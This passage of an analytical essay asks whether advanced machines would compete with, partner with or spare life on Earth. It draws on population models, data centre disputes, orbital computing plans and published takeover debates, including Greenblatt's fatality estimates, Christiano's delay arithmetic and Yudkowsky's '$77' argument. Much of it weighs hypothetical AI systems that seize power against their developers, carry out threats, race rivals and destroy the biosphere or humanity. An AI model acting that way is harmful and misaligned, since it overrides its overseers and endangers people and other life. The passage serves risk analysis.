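The effect of humans on wild mammals is a better guide to speed, and it includes both consumption and displacement. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals contained about 20 million tonnes of carbon before many of the largest species began dying out around 50,000 years ago, and that they contain about 3 million now. The carbon in marine mammals fell from about 20 million tonnes to 4 million.

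At sea, the cause was mostly hunting. Whalers killed whales for oil and meat, and as blue whales became rare in the Southern Ocean, the fleets turned to fin whales and then to the smaller sei whales. A ship hunting fin whales could still kill any blue whale it met, so scarcity did little to protect blue whales. An international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, and several species have since partly recovered.

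People hunted many large land animals, and a changing climate probably contributed to some of the early losses. Farming has since taken almost half of the world's habitable land. A farmer who ploughs a grassland may never kill an antelope, but the antelopes there lose their habitat. The spread of farmland is harder to stop than whaling, because people found substitutes for whale oil, while a growing population still needs fields.

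People eat cattle, sheep and pigs in enormous numbers, yet livestock have multiplied so much that the total mass of mammals is now about four times what it was before the large animals died out. Being eaten has not reduced livestock numbers, because the people who eat these animals need them and can plan ahead. Wild animals that people neither ate nor needed had no such protection. Some mammals did better as food than as competitors, at least in numbers, though not necessarily in quality of life.

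### Partnership

Two kinds of life can also become partners, as the ancestors of mitochondria and their host cells did. These ancestors were bacteria that may have entered the host cell as prey or parasites, but they could use oxygen to release energy, and the host could supply food. The equations can represent this kind of help with a negative overlap, so that an increase in one population raises the level of the other.

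Suppose that machines still have an overlap of 0.3 on life, but life now helps the machines, so that b is −0.5. With both capacities at 100, life settles at 61 and machines at 130. If life disappeared, the machines would fall to 100, so they would lose by destroying life even though they keep it below its capacity.

Relations between people and machines are like this today, because people build, power and repair the machines. As machines took over these jobs, b would rise towards 0, and it would become positive once life's only effect on the machines was to use land and energy that they could use. A partnership formed now would protect life only if something kept the machines from becoming self-sufficient, or if life offered them something they could not replace.

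### Whether machines would move elsewhere

Machines could leave much of the Earth alone if their niche moved away from ours. Space has several things that machines can use and organisms cannot. Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives roughly 1,360 watts, about seven times the average at ground level, and in some orbits the Sun almost never sets. The dark sky can absorb any amount of waste heat. The asteroids contain metal, carbon and water, which machines could mine without destroying forests.

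Some people go further and expect very advanced machines to use resources that we don't, much as humans use coal and uranium, which are useless to ants. But people have mostly added new resources without giving up old ones. The world now burns about twice as much wood and other traditional plant fuel as it did in 1800, and people still dig up ants' nests when they want the land.

Moving to space would also have to be worthwhile. Asteroids contain far more metal than any mine on Earth, but mining companies all still work on Earth because it is cheaper. A machine economy would begin here too, surrounded by mines, roads and power stations. Space would become more attractive as the best sites on Earth filled up, but by then there might be little room left on Earth for anything else.

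Ellen expects some machines to stay whatever the others do, because nothing coordinates a whole population's departure. Leaving also takes resources that a machine could use to make more machines at home, so selection would favour those that stayed.

He is probably right that some would stay if nothing prevented it, but that alone would not cause extinction. In the example above, life survives with 93 units of machinery on Earth and disappears only when the machines' capacity there exceeds 333. The outcome depends on how much machinery stays and what it takes. An enforced limit could keep that amount low, while a few machines free to multiply could soon fill the planet again. Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system would not protect life, since machines could use the Earth as well as everything else in it.

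### Data centres on the ground

Machines and living things now share the same places. Data centres need land, electricity and often water for cooling, and people object to them for these reasons. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents protested about its use of water and power in a desert. That month, a judge in Virginia voided the rezoning of about 2,000 acres for data centres next to a Civil War battlefield. In Chile, an environmental court partly withdrew Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago in 2024 over concerns about the local water supply, and Google said it would redesign the project to use air cooling.

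Electricity is the scarcest of these resources in some places. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin.

Nationally, data centres use less water than the disputes might suggest. US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what American farms withdraw for irrigation in four hours. Their water use can still be a serious burden on a single town or aquifer. The power stations that supply data centres use much more water than the data centres do.

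These disputes are between people, since the machines do not compete on their own behalf. Companies want the machines, neighbours want the water or the quiet, and councils and courts decide between them. The disputes show that computing and life need some of the same things today, so their niches overlap. They also show that human institutions can limit the competition as long as the machines' owners have to obey them.

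### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, partly because land and grid power are scarce on Earth. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, which uses at most about 0.7 kilowatts. Data centres on Earth used an average of 55 gigawatts that year, almost 80 million times as much.

In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a proposal for groups of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and communicate by laser. It planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Google calculated that a solar panel in the right orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. It also estimated that the cost of launching such a system could be comparable to the cost of powering a data centre on Earth if launch prices fell below $200 per kilogram,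 which it thought might happen by the mid-2030s.

SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Nobody has built anything close to that scale.

Sceptics cite launch costs, radiation damage and the need for repairs. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the idea ridiculous under current conditions, citing launch costs and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in space. Cooling is another common objection. Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it.

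Cooling is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels the system needs anyway. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off up to about 920 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so radiating a gigawatt would take about 1.1 square kilometres, ignoring any sunlight that falls on the radiator. Supplying that gigawatt would take about 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels that are 20% efficient. The radiators would still be heavy and expensive to launch.

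Even a successful orbital data centre would only partly separate the niches of machines and living things. It would use sunlight that no plant needs, but its chips and panels, and the rockets that launch them, would all come from mines and factories on Earth. If cheap power in orbit led companies to build much more computing, these mines and factories would have to grow. Only factories in space, supplied from the Moon or asteroids, would let the machine population grow without taking more from the Earth, and no company has such a factory.

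### Lovelock and the need for a cool planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, argued that machines that stayed on Earth would have a reason to protect life. The hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that hyperintelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would come to dominate the planet. He thought they would need organic life to keep the Earth from overheating, and would therefore want to keep humans too, perhaps as pets.

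If he is right, life helps machines, and b is negative even for machines that can build and repair themselves. Those machines would then depend on life in the way that sustains a partnership.

Some of the science supports him. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years. Carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and reactions with rock slowly remove it from the air. Plants and soil microbes speed up these reactions. In 1989 the Earth scientists David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated that without this effect the planet would be roughly 15 to 45°C warmer, depending on how much life speeds up the reactions. Losing all life would also have a quicker effect. If the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things entered the air, which already holds about 900 billion, the extra carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by about 2°C, or less once the sea absorbed some of it.

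However, life doesn't reliably keep the climate comfortable. The oxygen from cyanobacteria may have destroyed much of the methane that was warming the early Earth, and a long series of ice ages followed.

A larger difficulty is that the help is slow and machines could replace it. The reactions with rock take hundreds of thousands of years to remove a large excess of carbon dioxide, far too slow to cancel the waste heat of a machine economy that doubles every few years. Over longer periods, a sunshade between the Earth and the Sun could offset the Sun's brightening. Blocking 1% of the sunlight would take about 1.5 million square kilometres of thin material, an area the size of Mongolia. This would be an enormous project for people today, but machines would have 100 million years to do it. They could also remove carbon dioxide from the air or move somewhere cooler.

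Lovelock's argument is therefore strongest for an early period, when machines depend on the Earth but cannot yet control its climate. Even then, it does not support his conclusion about people, because plants, plankton and soil microbes do nearly all the cooling, while humans burn fuel and clear forests. A machine that valued life only for its effect on the temperature would keep the forests and might well regard people as a cause of the warming it wanted to prevent.

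## What it would cost machines to leave life alone

A machine that had no use for forests might still spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. An advanced machine civilisation with the resources of space could leave the Earth alone by giving up a tiny part of what it owned. Writers on AI largely agree that the sacrifice would be small, but they disagree about whether that would make life any safer.

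### Earth's share of sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches the Earth's orbit, it covers a sphere whose radius d is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R, 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, so its share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

A machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for the Earth would lose at least the sunlight that the Earth receives. A simple gap would let through far more, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the collectors were halfway between the two, the gap would have to be half as wide as the Sun for light from the Sun's whole face to reach the Earth. About 5.5 millionths of the Sun's output would pass through, which is about 12,000 times what the Earth receives. More collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that missed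 the Earth.

### The billionaire's $77

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky responds to people who think superintelligences will ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. He multiplies the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth by the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, and gets $77.18. Arnault won't give someone $77 unless he wants to, even though it is a tiny part of his wealth. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion payments of that size, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

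Some readers of the MIRI essay pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, around $100 million by one count. Another thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already had. One imagined a future AI explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier AI model would want one too. Giving a billionth of its wealth to each of a billion claimants would leave a machine with nothing.

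Yudkowsky's example shows that needing few resources to leave life alone would not give machines a reason to do it. They might still have other reasons, and he says he is refuting only the argument from the size of the solar system.

### The price of a delay

Christiano starts from similarly small numbers but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference about people would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more to protect nature or avoid killing strangers.

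Most of the price comes from delay. Machines that kept the Earth livable would have to build their industry more slowly, and Christiano guesses that this would cost them about a month. A delay matters to machines that want to settle other galaxies because the universe is expanding. Even at almost the speed of light, a probe that left today could never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so a year's delay costs

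3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything the machines could ever reach. A month costs about one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Giving up the Sun permanently would cost much less than that. If machines could reach 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the Sun would be one star in 2 × 10²¹.

### A small share or a large amount

On the same assumptions, one part in 5.5 billion is between three and four galaxies. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that a slight preference would not be enough to make a machine give up so much. If peaches and apples take up the same space in a bag, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a machine might prefer a universe with a living Earth to the same universe without one, yet prefer three more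 galaxies full of computers to a living Earth.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources however rich one becomes. He thinks most people have it, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Other commenters thought this was a human quirk that an advanced machine would be unlikely to share. Neither side has direct evidence, because no machine has ever controlled resources on that scale.

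Soares has a different objection. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects it to build an improved version and let the original humans die. He compares this to people who preserve a wilderness but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people themselves, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

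Christiano answers that there are many ways an AI could care a little about the civilisation that created it, and that he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules them all out. Another commenter suggests that AI systems trained on human culture might learn to respect boundaries. Such a machine would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming existing ones. This would avoid Soares's problem, because making an improved copy of someone would not count as leaving them alone.

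These replies are good reasons to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but much weaker reasons to expect survival. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would be about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths. A machine that acts on a weak preference for keeping people alive might equally act on a weak preference for rearranging the Earth in some way that kills them.

### Machines in a hurry

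Christiano considers war between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. Suppose two rival machine economies each double in size every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It would end up about 6% smaller than its rival. That percentage is nearly four billion times the share of galaxies that all machines together would lose by pausing for a month.

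Christiano also expects danger from AI systems that are only just strong enough to take over. They might carry out threats to make people surrender, or kill people because they could not otherwise be sure of winning. Other machines might be too impatient to wait a month, or might use Earth for a giant data centre. He considers each of these causes more likely than complete indifference.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI could take its time, and people's survival would depend mainly on its goals. If several AI systems of similar strength shared the world, they could agree to limit their race for resources, much as countries agree to limit weapons. But one commenter notes that they could also divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations.

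### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025 Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified these arguments in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

He thinks the largest risk of extinction comes from industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart. He reasons as follows:

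1. There is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the machines are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%.
3. There is a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger. This cuts the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, which raises the result to about 72%.
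4. The machines might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves the odds a little more.

This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt then adds two other causes.

| Cause | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% |
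| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| Total, rounded | 25% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

All of these inputs are judgements, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". The result depends heavily on the first number, the chance that AI would care at least a little, which one commenter on the Redwood Research post put at 10–15% at most. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the figure in the third step from 72% to 13% and makes extinction much more likely.

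Greenblatt's 85% includes the chance that someone else offers the machines something in exchange for sparing us. The offer might come from aliens the machines meet later, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough on their own to spare us at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason at about 75%, provided that they care about such trades and nobody offers them more for something else. His optimism therefore depends more on trade than on the machines' own concern for us. He also put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35%, up from his earlier estimate.

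John-Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt's post, expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so the machines would either lose or have to eliminate them. Working hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage, but deaths could rise very quickly once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

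Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a few survivors in something like a zoo. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. That figure follows if the 63% are the cases without a takeover and about half of people die in the middle group:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

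His point about resistance is a good objection to any forecast in which people just wait for the oceans to boil. It is weaker against a takeover so gradual that people never see a reason to fight. The airliner comparison also has little bearing on machines that deliberately keep some people alive.

### Shelters are cheaper than a planet

Both estimates count human deaths. Forests could have much worse odds, because machines could keep people alive without keeping the Earth habitable.

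Greenblatt thinks machines could build their industry at full speed, move people into shelters before the environment became deadly, and then keep building. He expects sheltering people to delay them by less than a month, whereas leaving the Earth intact would probably delay them by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. By the calculation above, a month's delay would lose them about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, one year 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and three years 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If sparing the Earth took a full year, a machine willing to give up at most 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe would build the shelters and destroy the biosphere.

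The shelters would need little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. If indoor crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts of light, about four times as much energy as people use today but only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt expects uploads to need even less energy. Some commenters think a machine would instead store human minds as data and run them only if someone wanted to buy them.

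A machine that also cared about whales or chimpanzees would need far more resources to protect them, as another commenter points out, because wild species depend on each other in complicated ways. Leaving the Earth alone might be easier than building a shelter for every ecosystem. The biosphere's survival may therefore depend on whether machines care about living things in general, since machines that cared only about people could move all eight billion of them indoors and let the rest of life on Earth die.

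### Hot dogs, buns and horses

People might also survive by trading with machines, relying on comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

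Freedonia is faster at both jobs. But in the time each country takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns by making hot dogs. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and works less than it would have without trade.

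But Freedonia saves only one hour by trading. If it could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would do better to invade. Yudkowsky makes this point about Europeans in the Americas, who often gained more from the land than they would have from trading with the people who lived there. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) adds that the economist David Ricardo's original model assumes both sides can refuse to trade. A superintelligence strong enough to take what it wants would not have to give people that choice.

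Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour became worth less than their keep. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account of how tractors and other engines reduced the need for draught horses, many of which went to slaughter. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but if a horse's work is worth $2 a day and its keep costs $3, its owner saves money by getting rid of it. The number of horses has since risen to more than six million, mostly because people enjoy having them.

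*What About The Horses?* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2025) argues that people may escape the fate of horses. A discussion of his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, lists three differences between people and horses. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI may not be a perfect substitute for people. People can use new technology to become more productive, which horses could not do. People also own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

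The first difference disappears if machines can do every job. A commenter on *What About The Horses?* adds that raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. But he warns that this may not continue once machines can replace people in all kinds of work.

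A standard economic model shows how wages could fall. Suppose output depends on N workers, human or machine, and on a fixed supply R of land, energy and materials. The wage is then proportional to

A × (R / N)ᵃ

where A measures technology and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of R. If a is 0.3 and the number of workers grows a thousandfold, the wage falls to about an eighth. Better technology or more resources could make up for this, but they would have to keep pace with the copying of machines.

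In the same example, the owners of the land and energy would earn about 126 times as much as before. As in Hanson's upload economy, people could live well off their property as long as they kept it.

### Whether machines would respect property

In a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared living among far more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retired person has few skills to sell there and mainly needs the local people to obey the law and respect property. If machines kept peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, he thought, people could have a long and prosperous future. They would not need to own much, since one billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that now reaches the Earth.

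In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that an AI with no legal rights has reason to attack first, because people could switch it off or retrain it at any time. They propose to start by giving AI the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that it would have something to lose from a war and something to gain from trade. Barnett has also argued for giving AI systems legal freedoms, and thinks they will often do better by compromising than by fighting, as long as they grow stronger gradually.

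The main objection is that people's bargaining power would shrink. Suppose people and machines share 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 10 of them, and the winner would take the rest. If the machines have a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 units to them, so they would accept a peace that left people with up to 46. If their chance rises to 99.9% and a war would destroy only one unit, war is worth 98.9 units, and people can keep at most 1.1.

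Even 1.1 units would be ample. If the 100 units were the Sun's whole output, 1.1 units would be more than 20 million times the sunlight the Earth receives. The more serious problem is making a deal last. Machines that became stronger every year could demand a new deal every year, and a promise they made while weak would not bind them later unless someone could enforce it.

Hanson argues that machines would keep enforcing the law because they would need it themselves. But they could respect each other's property and still take ours. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* cites the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered the people whose land they wanted. A reader of the MIRI essay asks how we would protect the property of dogs, since anyone could trick a dog out of everything it owned. The reader suggests giving people a guaranteed income instead, but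 machines would need a reason to keep paying it.

Another reader thinks machines might spare people to show other powerful machines, including any built by aliens, that they are loyal to those who helped them. This is plausible if the other machines regard people as partners. But if they see us as something like rocks, as a reply suggests, they would learn little about how a machine treats its equals from watching it kill us.

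None of these arrangements directly protects wild organisms, which cannot own property or make contracts. A forest would be safe only if its owners wanted to keep it, and people have often sold forests to the highest bidder.

### What machines could learn from life

Machines might keep living things in order to study them. Life on Earth has evolved for about 3.7 billion years, and nobody has found life anywhere else. In 2023 Elon Musk gave a similar reason for trying to build a "maximally curious" AI at his company xAI, saying that such an AI would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without it.

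Machines could have a reason to leave life alone even if they didn't care about it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that studying the living Earth would teach a machine something that increased its eventual resources by a thousandth. The expected gain is one part in a billion, more than five times the loss from a year's delay. Extinction is also permanent, so a machine that was unsure what it might want to know later would have a reason to wait.

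A machine could keep much of the information in living things without keeping the organisms. A human genome has about three billion letters and fits into less than a gigabyte. At one gigabyte each, the genomes of ten million species would take up ten million gigabytes, far less than a large data centre can store. The machine could also freeze seeds and cells, or scan a few brains.

Genomes don't record, for example, how a forest recovers from a fire or what whales learn from each other. To study these, a machine would need living populations or very detailed simulations. But a few reserves might be enough, and the experiments might be cruel. The value of each new observation would probably fall over time, while a machine with an open-ended goal could always find another use for the land. A machine with no other reason to spare the Earth would protect it only as long as it expected to learn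 something there that it could not learn from its records.
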